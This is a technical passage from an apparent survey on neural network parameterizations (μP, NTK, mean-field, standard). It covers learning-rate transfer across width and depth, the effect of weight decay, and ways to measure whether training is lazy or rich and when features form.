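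Papers often write the same parameterization in different ways. Multiplying a layer's multiplier by c and dividing its initial weights by c leaves the initial function unchanged. Training also stays the same if the layer's learning rate is divided by c² for SGD or by c for Adam. This rescaling turns the mean-field row into the μP row without the hidden weights, so the two parameterizations are equivalent for a network with one hidden layer. It also turns the NTK row into the standard row with an SGD learning rate of 1/n in every layer except the input layer.

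These equivalences assume exact arithmetic. Adam divides by the gradient size plus a small constant, ε, and some parameterizations make gradients so small in wide networks that ε makes up most of the divisor. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* that this would harm the mean-field form most, and their experimental results matched the prediction. After they corrected for ε, equivalent parameterizations performed very similarly.

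Their work also suggests that settings can transfer without μP. They trained tens of thousands of transformer language models, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. Settings transferred under all four parameterizations in the table when each layer type had its own learning-rate rule. The best results with Adam came from combining the standard initial variances with the μP learning rates of 1, 1/n and 1/n. This combination differs from μP only in its output variance, which is 1/n instead of 1/n².

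According to Yang and Hu's theory, this combination should fail. Suppose each neuron in the last hidden layer changes by order 1, and the changes line up with the initial output weights, which have size 1/√n. The output then shifts by n × 1/√n = √n, or 64 at width 4,096. If the changes do not line up, most of the sum cancels and the shift is of order 1. Everett and colleagues measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. In the output layer, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard and NTK forms, and above 0.9 under μP and the mean-field form. Their measure covers the whole layer, not just this product, so it is indirect evidence that the theory assumes too much alignment. A reader needs to know each layer's learning rate, as well as that the network uses the "standard parameterization", to tell which regime it is in.

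### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Suppose that a search at width 256 finds a best Adam learning rate of 0.01 for all layers, with initial variances of 1/n in the hidden and output layers. The target network has width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. Under μP the settings become:

| | Typical initial weight | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | unchanged | 0.01, unchanged |
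| Hidden weights | 0.0625 to 0.0156 | 0.01 to 0.000625 |
| Output weights | 0.0625 to 0.0039 | 0.01 to 0.000625 |

Here, μP and standard parameterization are identical at the base width of 256 and differ only at other widths. Transformers need one more adjustment. Their attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors of dimension d by taking their dot product, which μP divides by d instead of the usual √d because training makes the two vectors correlated.

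*Tensor Programs V* introduced this method of tuning small models to train large ones. In one test, as the width of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 increased from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten under standard parameterization but stayed the same under μP. In another test, the researchers tuned a translation model at a quarter of its final width and copied the settings to the full model. Training diverged under standard parameterization, but under μP the copied settings gave slightly better results than tuning the full model directly with the same compute.

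The best-known test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The researchers searched for settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, which they made by shrinking the width from 4,096 to 256 and keeping all 32 residual blocks. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. With the settings they found, the large model reached a final validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. It also did about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on their evaluations.

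*Tensor Programs V* acknowledges flaws in that comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the μP model trained in 32-bit arithmetic while the baseline used 16-bit. Either difference could account for part of the improvement. The test does show that settings from a model 168 times smaller were good enough to train the large one. Dropout, weight decay and other forms of regularization did not transfer this way, because the right amount depends on both model size and the quantity of data.

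Two networks can share the same best hyperparameters and still learn different functions. If they learned the same function, training the larger one would be pointless. *Tensor Programs V* treats this as a puzzle, because the best learning rate settles at modest widths while the loss and the learned function keep changing. A safety researcher can therefore use μP to keep the strength of feature learning comparable across widths, but this does not guarantee that the features themselves match.

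### What has been proved about transfer

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges. The proof covers linear networks with any number L of hidden matrices, which are trained by gradient descent on squared error while the input and output weights keep their random initial values. Hayou defines transfer to mean that, for a given number of training steps, the learning rate that minimizes the training loss approaches a fixed number above zero as the width grows. The limit must be above zero because a best rate that converges to zero is useless for choosing a setting.

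After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η:

f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L.

Under μP, φ₁ approaches a constant, while each later coefficient φₖ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2). The initial output f₀ also tends to zero. In a wide network the output is therefore almost linear in η, and the loss is a parabola whose lowest point no longer depends on width. With m training examples, that point is

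η∞ = (m/L) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²,

where y lists the targets and K contains the dot products between inputs, divided by the input dimension. For a single example whose input entries have a mean square of 1, the formula reduces to 1/L. A network with three trained matrices thus has a best first step of 1/3, whatever its target. At finite width, the best rate differs from this limit by an amount of order 1/√n.

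Under standard parameterization, the output weights are √n times larger. This makes φ₁ grow in proportion to n, and the best learning rate falls towards zero.

The algebra is much harder for later steps because the gradients depend on η. Hayou proved that the coefficients still approach fixed values, so the best learning rate converges whenever the limiting loss has a single lowest point. The proof does not establish how fast it converges after the first step, and transfer is useful at width 256 only if convergence is fast. In a 2026 presentation, Hayou lists the convergence speed as an open question, along with nonlinear networks, other optimizers and training times that grow with width. Transfer also appeared in simulations with nonlinear networks and Adam, but the theorem doesn't cover those settings.

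Training time may be the most important gap. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP transfer with a simpler method on mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The simpler method keeps one learning rate for all layers and predicts it from a formula fitted to smaller runs:

η = 38.5 · N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35),

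where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or word fragments). They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Both models scored higher on English and Chinese knowledge tests with the fitted rate than with μP transfer.

According to the formula, training a model of the same size on ten times as much data lowers the best learning rate by more than half. μP has no term for this, so Zhou and colleagues added a separate correction for training length. They also adjusted weight decay, which other researchers have found to affect transfer. An error in either adjustment could explain the result, so the comparison does not isolate the width rule. The comparison also tests which method gives the better large model, whereas a study of feature formation needs the same regime at each width. μP can be the right choice for such a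 study even when another rule reaches a lower loss.

Some recent language models combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process text through a running memory. Earlier theory gave state-space blocks their own scaling rules. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learning rate drifted with width under those special rules. Under plain μP with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, it stayed the same across an eightfold range of widths. The learning rates tested were about a factor of three apart, so smaller shifts could have gone unnoticed.

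### Scaling with depth

The 1/L in Hayou's formula means that a learning rate that transfers across widths need not transfer across depths. Most deep networks today are residual, so each block adds a correction to a running vector h. With L blocks, a depth rule takes the form

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L⁻ᵖ Fₗ(hₗ),

where Fₗ is the block, such as an attention layer or a small fully connected network. Ordinary practice corresponds to p = 0.

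At initialization, the corrections are roughly independent, so their variances sum to about L × L^(−2p) = L^(1−2p). This sum doesn't grow with depth if p is at least 1/2 (*MuCon*, 2026). Two papers proposed p = 1/2, which multiplies each block by 1/√L. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) combined this scaling with μP and found that learning rates transferred across width and depth in convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) reported transfer across depth for networks with one layer per block.

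Transformer blocks contain more than one layer, and this turns out to matter. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, illustrate the problem with a block that has just two weights, F(h) = w₂w₁h. Unlike the initial corrections, the changes made by training can all push h in the same direction. Each block should therefore change h by about 1/L, so that L blocks together change it by order 1. This requires each weight to move by Δw ~ L^(p−1). The change due to one block is then

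L⁻ᵖ(w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂)h + L⁻ᵖΔw₁Δw₂h.

The first term is linear in the weight changes and has size 1/L, as intended. The second has size L^(p−2), so the ratio of the second to the first is L^(p−1). For p = 1/2, this ratio is 1/√L, which is about 50% with 4 blocks, 12.5% with 64 and 9% with 128. As depth grows, each block behaves more like its linear approximation, so each block becomes lazy even if the running vector h changes a lot. With p = 1, the ratio is the same at every depth. Dey and colleagues call this version CompleteP.

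They tested the rules on transformer language models with 2 to 128 layers. In short runs of 300 million tokens, only the 1/L rule kept the best learning rate and the best initialization scale stable across depths. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how much less compute each depth rule needed to reach the same loss as μP without depth scaling. A negative number means the rule needed more compute.

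| | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√L per block | −19.6% | −23.7% |
| 1/L per block | 11.8% | 34.4% |

The 1/√L rule was thus worse than no depth rule in these runs. The savings were estimated from scaling curves fitted to only three model sizes, but the rules rank in the same order by measured loss. Using the best learning rate also mattered less in the longer runs than in the short ones, so a mismatched depth rule may do more harm in short experiments. The laziness argument plausibly explains the results, but Dey and colleagues checked for the vanishing second term only in the toy network, not in the transformers.

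In practice, researchers apply both depth rules relative to a base model. If the network in the earlier example also grows from 4 layers to 32, the 1/L rule gives each block a multiplier of 1/8 and keeps the hidden AdamW learning rate at 0.000625. The 1/√L rule gives each block a multiplier of about 0.35 and lowers the learning rate further, to about 0.00022. Combining the multiplier from one rule with the learning rate from the other would make the strength of feature learning vary with depth.

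Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, explain why the earlier papers disagreed. A block with one layer has no product of two weight changes, so any multiplier up to order 1/√L is acceptable, but a block with two or more layers needs 1/L. They derive learning-rate rules for many optimizers, including Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, from limits on the size of each weight matrix and its updates. On GPT-2-style models, the 1/L version transferred reliably, while standard parameterization and the 1/√L version often did not. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) also supports the 1/L rule, proving without assumptions about initialization that this scaling is enough to keep bounds on the slope and curvature of the loss independent of depth.

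*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) keeps the older 1/√L rule for optimizers that hold the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. It proves that, with a constant learning rate, this rule keeps the change in the network's function independent of depth. But the proof assumes steps small enough for a linear approximation, which omits the product of weight changes that Dey and colleagues' objection depends on. The objection therefore still stands, and 1/L remains the better-supported choice for transformers.

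## Checking which regime a training run is in

A scaling rule predicts how strongly a network will learn features as it grows, but a real training run can violate the rule's assumptions, so the regime is worth measuring directly. Researchers can track how far the hidden activations or the tangent kernel move during training, compare the network with a linearized copy of itself, or vary the output scale.

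### Changes in hidden activations

The cheapest measurement needs only a fixed batch of a few hundred inputs. Record a layer's activations h₀ on this batch before training and hₜ after t steps, and compute the relative change

r = ‖hₜ − h₀‖ / ‖h₀‖.

This takes one extra forward pass per checkpoint, and the values are useful from the first few training steps. A coordinate check plots such a quantity against width. The best-known version plots the size of the activations, ‖hₜ‖, which shows whether they explode or vanish. But a vector can change direction without changing length, so r is the better indicator of feature learning.

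Neither version reveals which layer caused a change. Haas, Bordt and colleagues, in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, therefore split the change in a layer's output into two parts:

Δh = ΔW·xₜ + W₀·Δx.

Here x is the layer's input, W₀ its initial weights and ΔW the change in those weights. The first term is the effect of the layer's own learning, and the second is the effect of changes in earlier layers. In a GPT-style language model, the first term shrank in proportion to 1/n for the last normalization layer, which rescales activations to a standard size. The total change in that layer's output still seemed equal at every width because the rest came from earlier layers.

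The split also works in smaller networks. In a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the first term followed the predicted trend from width 64 upwards, while the plain change in activations followed it only above a width of about 4,000, even after a single step. The plain check could therefore show the wrong trend at widths of 64 to 1,024. The split avoids this and requires only a stored copy of the initial weights and one more multiplication per layer.

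A large r shows that the representation changed, but not that it became more useful. Haas and colleagues describe a change that persists at large width as necessary but not sufficient for features that generalize well.

### Changes in the tangent kernel

For m probe inputs, the tangent kernel is an m × m table K of the overlaps between their gradients. Its relative change is

‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖,

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is closest to the definition of the lazy regime, but it costs more. With 200 probe inputs and 10 million weights, the gradients contain 2 billion numbers, which take up 8 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. A classifier with ten outputs needs ten times as many. Processing one layer at a time saves memory, but not computation.

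The formula mixes changes in size with changes in shape. If every entry of K doubles, the relative change is 100%, yet under squared error and very small steps the network only follows the same path twice as fast. The quantity

1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖),

where ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, ignores the overall size. It is zero if the kernel has only been rescaled.

To find out whether the change has anything to do with the task, one can compare the kernel with the labels. If y lists the labels of the probe inputs, coded as +1 and −1, their alignment is

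A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²).

A is 1 when inputs with the same label are similar under the kernel and inputs with different labels are opposite. If all inputs are unrelated under the kernel, A is 1/√m for m inputs, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. Some data sets give a high A before training, so its rise during training matters more than its final value. A also rises when the network learns a shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the training labels too.

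Haas and colleagues derived how the kernel changes at each step in a two-layer linear network that trains repeatedly on one example. If the output starts at 0, the target is 1 and the steps are small, their equations give the following total changes:

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| μP | 41% | 41% |
| NTK parameterization | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Standard, with a learning rate proportional to 1/n | 0.003% | 0.00001% |

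With a single input, the kernel is a single number and can change only in size, so its change understates how far the activations move. Under the NTK parameterization, the hidden vector changes by a fraction of order 1/√n, but mostly at right angles to itself, so its length changes by a fraction of only about 1/n. Nonlinear networks with many inputs can change more, so the table shows trends rather than typical values.

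### A linearized copy and a sweep of output scale

The linear expansion around the initial weights is itself a model that one can train. Give it the same data in the same order, with the same loss and learning rate, and compare its predictions g with the network's predictions f on new inputs:

D = ‖f − g‖ / ‖f − f₀‖,

where f₀ is the output of the untrained network. A value near zero means that the network has behaved like a linear model in its weights. Each step of the copy takes up to about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

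The comparison needs new inputs because the network and its linearized copy may both fit the training data perfectly. For example, the earlier diagonal linear network, trained on the input (2, 1) with initial weights of 0.1, learned the coefficients (0.95, 0.10), whereas its linearized copy would learn (0.8, 0.4). Both output 2 on the training input, but on the new input (0, 1) the network outputs 0.10 and the copy outputs 0.4. With initial weights of 10, both output 0.4 on the new input. A study of misgeneralization should therefore include its altered test inputs in the comparison.

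D can also be large simply because the copy fits slowly, as the lazy version of VGG-11 apparently did, or because it needs a different learning rate. Comparing the two models' training losses first would reveal this.

A researcher can check the regime without access to the network's internals by varying the output scale α. She trains the network with the original α and with values ten times larger and smaller, starting each run from an output of zero and adjusting its learning rate. She then computes the disagreement ‖f_α − f_10α‖ / ‖f_α‖ on new inputs. If raising α has no effect on the predictions, the original run was probably already lazy.

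Results can also be insensitive to α when α is very small, since Atanasov and colleagues found that networks in that range learned similar functions. Telling the two cases apart requires raising α until the results settle at their lazy values, then checking whether the original run matches them. Even a sweep of five scales, four learning rates and three seeds takes 60 runs. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the logits (the raw outputs) apart after the network has classified every example correctly, so a run can begin lazy and leave the lazy regime late. A comparison at one early checkpoint is therefore not enough.

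### Why the trend with width matters

Suppose that training changes the activations by 24% at width 256. This could be a fixed proportion that would stay the same in a wider network, or it could be part of a decline towards zero. A second measurement separates the two possibilities. If the change is 12% at width 1,024, the slope on logarithmic axes is

log(0.12/0.24) / log(1,024/256) = −0.5,

which predicts about 3% at width 16,384. If the change is still 24%, the slope is zero. Two points can mislead when results vary between seeds, so four or more widths and several seeds per width are safer. Haas and colleagues averaged their coordinate checks over four seeds.

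Even a clean trend can break at larger widths, because two effects that scale differently with width may contribute to the same quantity, and the weaker one in small networks may dominate in large ones. If one effect is 100 times stronger at width 256, but the other grows relative to it as the square root of width, they become equal only at a width of 256 × 100², or about 2.6 million. Everett and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the layers' learning rates can stay hidden in the same way until a model passes some threshold.

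Haas and colleagues trained a three-layer network under standard parameterization with the same learning rate at every width. Up to width 16,384, the updates of the input and hidden layers grew more slowly with width than the theory predicted, by a factor of √n. This happened because the initial output weights were still much larger than their updates and so controlled the gradients. When they set these initial weights to zero, the predicted trends appeared even in small networks. By measuring the effects of the initial weights and the updates separately and extrapolating both trends, they estimated that the ordinary network would switch to the predicted behaviour at a width of about 40 million, which is too large to test directly.

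### Why standard networks still learn features

Standard parameterization is the main example of a parameterization that does not by itself determine the regime. In practice, its best learning rate often falls with width n only as about 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n that theory requires for stability, yet training remains stable and the features keep changing.

Haas and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the loss function. As in the earlier linear example, one step of SGD changes the output by about ηχn, where χ is the output error. With η = 1/√n and an error of order 1, the output changes by about 64 at width 4,096. Under squared error, χ is the output minus the target, so the next error is also about 64. The next step grows in proportion, the oversized updates spread to the hidden layers, and training diverges.

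Cross-entropy first converts the logits into probabilities with a function called the softmax. The error is then the predicted probability minus the target, which always lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits become. The logits may grow without limit while the gradients and hidden activations stay stable. For networks with at least two hidden layers under SGD, Haas and colleagues distinguish three cases:

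| Learning rate | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/n or faster | Stable, features vanish | Stable, features vanish |
| Falls more slowly than 1/n, but at least as fast as 1/√n | Diverges | Logits grow, activations stay stable |
| Falls more slowly than 1/√n | Diverges | Diverges |

At exactly 1/√n, cross-entropy allows the hidden layers to learn features equally strongly at every width. They call the middle case "controlled divergence".

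To test this, they trained eight-layer networks up to width 16,384 on image data, and GPT-style models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In each setting they recorded the largest learning rate at which training did not fail, and rounded the exponent of its scaling with width to 0, −½ or −1. For standard parameterization, the exponent was −1 under squared error and −½ under cross-entropy. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore cuts the largest stable rate sixteenfold under squared error and fourfold under cross-entropy. In deep networks, the best learning rate was often close to the largest stable one.

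With Adam, the architecture mattered too. The exponent for GPT-style models was near −½, but it moved towards −1 when the researchers froze the adjustable scales in the normalization layers. Published models also fall between these values. Haas and colleagues calculated an exponent of −0.648 from the learning rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 models of different sizes, although batch size and depth changed along with width. *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization*, by the AI chip maker Cerebras, also notes that the tuned learning rates of popular language models change with model size.

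Haas and colleagues also tested two competing explanations. The first was that weight updates gradually lose their alignment with the activations they act on, which would make larger learning rates safe. After about 2,000 batches, this alignment still hardly depended on width. The second was that training recovers from an early spike in the loss. In a two-layer linear model, such recoveries did not raise the largest stable learning rate above 1/n.

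Their result does not mean that every layer is rich under standard parameterization, because at a learning rate of 1/√n the changes in the input layer still vanish as 1/n. They tested three-layer networks on an artificial task in which only two of 100 input coordinates determined the label. The networks generalized worse as they got wider, because the input layer no longer learned to pick out those two coordinates. Neither a single regime label for the whole network nor a measurement of the last hidden layer alone would reveal this.

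The growing logits also push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, and Haas and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this makes wide networks overconfident. Their proofs assume a fixed number of training steps as the width grows, and their experiments use each training example once, so neither covers small studies that repeat the same data for thousands of epochs. They also found that linear networks and shallow ReLU networks often have different learning-rate exponents from deep nonlinear networks, so a toy model's exponents may not carry over to deep nonlinear networks.

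### A transferable learning rate does not settle the regime

A best learning rate that stays constant across widths does not identify the regime. μP is best known for this property, but the other parameterizations can achieve it with a separate learning-rate rule for each type of layer. With these rules, Everett and colleagues fitted the best base learning rate, the one number left to tune, as a power of the width. The exponents were −0.05 for standard parameterization, −0.02 for NTK, −0.06 for μP and 0.26 for mean-field. Over their 128-fold range of widths, an exponent of −0.05 lowers the best rate by only about 22%. Mean-field deviated more, probably because of the constant ε in Adam.

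They also tuned the ratios between the layers' learning rates at width 1,024 and reused them in larger models. At 26.8 billion parameters, standard parameterization reached a loss of 2.572, compared with 2.599 for μP. The standard model with 15.3 billion parameters also beat the largest μP model. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured μP because only μP was given a separate rule for each layer.

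With a second set of rules, which assumes no alignment between updates and activations, the largest NTK and μP models reached slightly lower losses, but the best base learning rate did not transfer across widths. It scaled as width to the power of about −0.6, falling eighteenfold over the same range of widths.

Haas and colleagues dispute why the standard version transfers. Everett and colleagues' whole-layer measure of alignment mixes the two terms of the refined check. Measured separately, the initial output weights and the changes in the last hidden layer were as aligned as Yang and Hu's theory predicts. The logits should therefore grow with width. Haas and colleagues explain why this hardly happens in language models by the number of outputs, d. The largest factor by which the initial output weights can magnify a change, measured by the typical size of its entries, is roughly

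1 + √(n/d).

Between widths 256 and 4,096, this quantity rises only from 1.07 to 1.29 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but from 6.1 to 21 for ten image classes. Consistent with this, the best base learning rate of the standard version fell with width on all the image data sets tested. A recipe that transfers across widths on text may therefore fail on a classification task with few classes.

The best learning rate can transfer across widths without feature learning. Haas and colleagues trained only the output layer of two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, so the networks could not learn new hidden features. When they scaled the learning rate as 1/n, the best multiplier still transferred clearly across widths.

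### Weight decay and the later stages of training

The label "μP" can mislead as well, because its derivation describes the start of training. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, followed the rate of feature learning through whole runs. For a layer with weights W and output Y, they write the relative change in one step as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = R · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

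The alignment ratio R measures how much more strongly the weight update acts on a layer's inputs than the existing weights do, after adjusting for the sizes of both. At the start of training, R is proportional to √n, where n is the network's width. A network 16 times as wide therefore has an R four times as large, and μP makes the relative weight update four times smaller to compensate. But in experiments with LLaMA-style language models, R soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, μP's smaller updates would make features change four times more slowly in the wider network than in the narrower one.

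R falls because the batch is large. The weight update sums contributions from every token in the batch. A token's own contribution aligns fully with its activations, while each of the others is about 1/√n as strong. If the other contributions have random signs, B of them add up to about √(B/n), so they dominate once B is much larger than n. In these experiments, a batch had about a million tokens, and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. μP's assumption holds at first because early gradients are strongly correlated across tokens.

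Whether μP's reduction persists depends on weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. The usual version of AdamW multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from gradient updates, and the relative weight update settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). For the wider network, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative update settles at a quarter of the size. "Independent" weight decay multiplies λ by 16 to compensate, so ηλ and the final relative update stay the same.

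With independent weight decay, features changed at nearly the same rate across widths for most of training, and the best learning rate transferred between widths. Neither was true with standard weight decay. μP's smaller learning rate still matters at the beginning of training, when it reduces the wide network's updates to 1/16 of their size without it. This reduction fades as the weights approach their balance, so μP acts like an extra learning-rate warmup, a gradual increase from a low initial rate.

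To check this, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's learning-rate scaling and lengthened the warmup instead. With an ordinary linear warmup, the learning rate transferred poorly, even when the warmup took up half of training. Adding an exponential warmup sometimes worked as well as μP, but it could require tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The extra warmup was unnecessary for ImageNet classifiers. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* independently reports that μP transfer degrades after the early phase, and also fixes this by scaling the weight decay.

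All of these runs used AdamW, and Kosson and colleagues use "μP" to mean the simpler recipe from Everett and colleagues, with standard initial weights. Kosson and colleagues measure the change in a single step. If that rate is the same at every width, the regime is not drifting with width, but telling whether the network is lazy or rich requires the accumulated change since initialization.

Kosson and colleagues' finding that alignment becomes dependent on width doesn't necessarily contradict Haas and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Kosson and colleagues divide the effect of one update by the overall size of its entries. Haas and colleagues divide the effect of all updates so far by the most that those updates could stretch any input. An update that spreads over many directions can have low alignment by the first measure and high alignment by the second. Reported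 alignment is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

### Whether a finite network has a regime at all

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026) argue in *Mean field sequence* that asking which regime real models are in "doesn't make sense". The regimes are properties of infinitely wide networks, and the theorems that extend them to finite networks require widths far larger, relative to the training data, than those of any real model. They accept that particular phenomena in a finite network can resemble one limit or the other. In their view, learning MNIST looks like the kernel limit, while the circuits that networks form for modular addition match the mean-field limit, in which neurons learn features.

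The evidence on weight decay supports part of this objection. Infinite-width theory holds the batch size and number of steps fixed while the width grows, but language models train on batches with far more tokens than they have neurons per layer. The order of the limits can matter, so a theorem about infinite width doesn't establish which regime such a run is in.

However, we can still measure how lazy or rich a training run is. If the kernel changes by 0.2%, the network stays close to a linear model in its weights, whether or not an infinite version of it exists. If the kernel changes fiftyfold, it does not. In the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, networks passed smoothly from one behaviour to the other. "Lazy" and "rich" are useful names for the two ends of this range, as long as the measured kernel change is reported with them.

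Vaintrob and Greenspan tested a finite network against the mean-field limit, in which each neuron responds to the combined output of all the others but has almost no influence on it. They trained a wide two-layer network, held its output fixed as a background, and trained 2,048 new neurons separately against it. Together, the new neurons formed the same pattern as the original ones and reached a similar loss. With a background closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not match it. The test shows that a limit can describe a particular finite network well, at least on a task with two-dimensional inputs.

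If r stays at 25% from width 256 to 4,096, then feature learning does not weaken over that range for that recipe, layer and stage of training. A difference in behaviour between those widths is then unlikely to come from a drift towards lazy training in that layer. This does not establish that the network belongs to a particular limit, and the trend may not hold at width 40,000, in other layers or in a longer run. Two networks with the same r may also have learned different features.

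## Predicting when features form

Feature learning can start late for two opposite reasons. If the initial weights are very small, the network's output stays near zero for a long time, and both training and test loss are flat until features form. If the initial weights or the output scale α is large, the network quickly fits the training data with its random initial features. The test loss then stays high until new features form, if they ever do, and this delay is one cause of grokking.

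| | Very small scale | Large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Flat, then drops | Drops at once |
| Test loss | Flat, then drops with the training loss | Stays high or rises, then drops late or never |
| To shorten the wait | Raise the scale | Lower the scale |

Since the remedies are opposite, it is worth checking the training loss before changing the scale to fix a flat test loss.

### The first plateau

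The simplest model of a plateau is a chain of L weights, all equal to w, with output f(x) = wᴸx. Let the target be x itself, with variance 1. The gradient for each weight is then the product of the other L − 1 weights times the error, 1 − wᴸ. While the output is near zero the error is close to 1, so

dw/dt = w^(L−1).

Integrating 1/w^(L−1) from the initial value a up to 1 gives the waiting time:

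- log(1/a) for L = 2
- (a^(−(L−2)) − 1)/(L − 2) for L > 2.

| Initial weight | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | about 5,000 |
| a = 0.005 | 5.3 | 199 | about 20,000 |

Halving the initial weights thus adds only 0.7 time units in a chain of two, but quadruples the time needed in a chain of four. In the longer chains, the weights are still tiny for nearly all of this time. With L = 3 and a = 0.01, they take 90 of the 99 units to grow from 0.01 to 0.1. At that point, the output is only 0.001 and the squared error has fallen by just 0.2%.

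Real networks have unequal weights and nonlinear neurons. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same scaling holds for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, and a single output. They assume gradient flow on squared error. If the first r layers start at a small scale a and the remaining layers at an ordinary scale, the time to leave the plateau is proportional to

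- 1/Γ for r = 1
- log(1/a)/Γ for r = 2
- a^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not on the total depth. In a ten-layer network with two small layers, the wait grows logarithmically as a shrinks. With four small layers, the wait quadruples each time a halves. Width, extra layers of ordinary scale and the activation function change only the constant factor.

Γ measures how strongly the labels correlate with the inputs. It is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each centred training input by its label and averaging the results. Features that point in partly opposite directions partly cancel in this average. For example, if the target contains two equally strong features and the inputs have equal variance in every direction, widening the angle between the features from 90° to 150° reduces Γ from 1.41 to 0.52 times its value for one feature alone.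 The plateau then lasts 2.7 times as long, although neither feature has become weaker.

Rawal and DeWeese tested these formulas on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used one MNIST condition to fix the unknown constant, then predicted escape times for other targets, other initialization scales, and CIFAR-10. The predictions were close, including when the targets came from the actual class labels. A researcher could make such predictions after one short calibration run, as long as the architecture and the number of small layers stay the same.

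The theory doesn't apply when Γ is zero, as in the parity tasks described earlier. The network must then leave the plateau through higher-order effects, on a different timescale. The theorem also doesn't cover later plateaus or ReLU, which is not smooth at zero.

### Features that appear one after another

After the first plateau, the loss may fall in several steps. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain such steps with a linear network that gives each input xᵢ its own pair of weights, pᵢ and qᵢ. The network learns a coefficient cᵢ = pᵢqᵢ for each input, and the correct coefficient is Sᵢ. If the two weights start equal and small, then

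cᵢ(t)/Sᵢ = 1 / (1 + (Sᵢ/cᵢ(0) − 1) · e^(−2Sᵢvᵢt)),

where vᵢ is the variance of xᵢ. This is an S-shaped curve: each weight scales the other's gradient, so growth is slow at first and then speeds up. The coefficient reaches half its final value at

t = log(Sᵢ/cᵢ(0) − 1) / (2Sᵢvᵢ).

The features with the largest Sᵢvᵢ, meaning those most correlated with the target, therefore appear first. The initialization affects how clearly the steps separate. The next table compares two features whose correct coefficients are both 1 but whose variances are 1 and 0.5.

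| Initial coefficient | First feature half learned | Second feature half learned | Progress of the second when the first is 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 | 9.2 | 3% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 | 18.4 | 0.03% |

With only one weight per input, both features would start to grow immediately, and the second would be 68% learned when the first reached 90%. The distinct stages come from multiplying small weights together.

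Nam and colleagues also tested their model on a two-layer ReLU network that had to learn many parity tasks, some much more frequent than others. After they calibrated the model on one task, it closely predicted when the network would learn the rest. Because they had built the parity functions into the model, it explains the order and timing of learning but not how a network discovers a parity function.

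The same pattern may extend to other architectures. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural Quadratic Forms* that hidden neurons, attention heads, convolutional channels and experts in a mixture all follow the same kind of equation when their weights are near zero. To leading order, the output is a sum of products of two weights, as in the model above. If the features don't interfere with one another, each forms after a time proportional to log(1/a) divided by its growth rate. The gaps between these times grow without limit as a approaches zero.

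When a network learns many features whose strengths and growth rates follow power laws, the separate steps in the loss merge into a smooth power-law curve. A network can therefore learn individual features abruptly even when its loss curve is smooth. But the power law appears only if the data and network have the right structure. An ordinary network that Ziyin and colleagues trained on raw inputs did not follow one.

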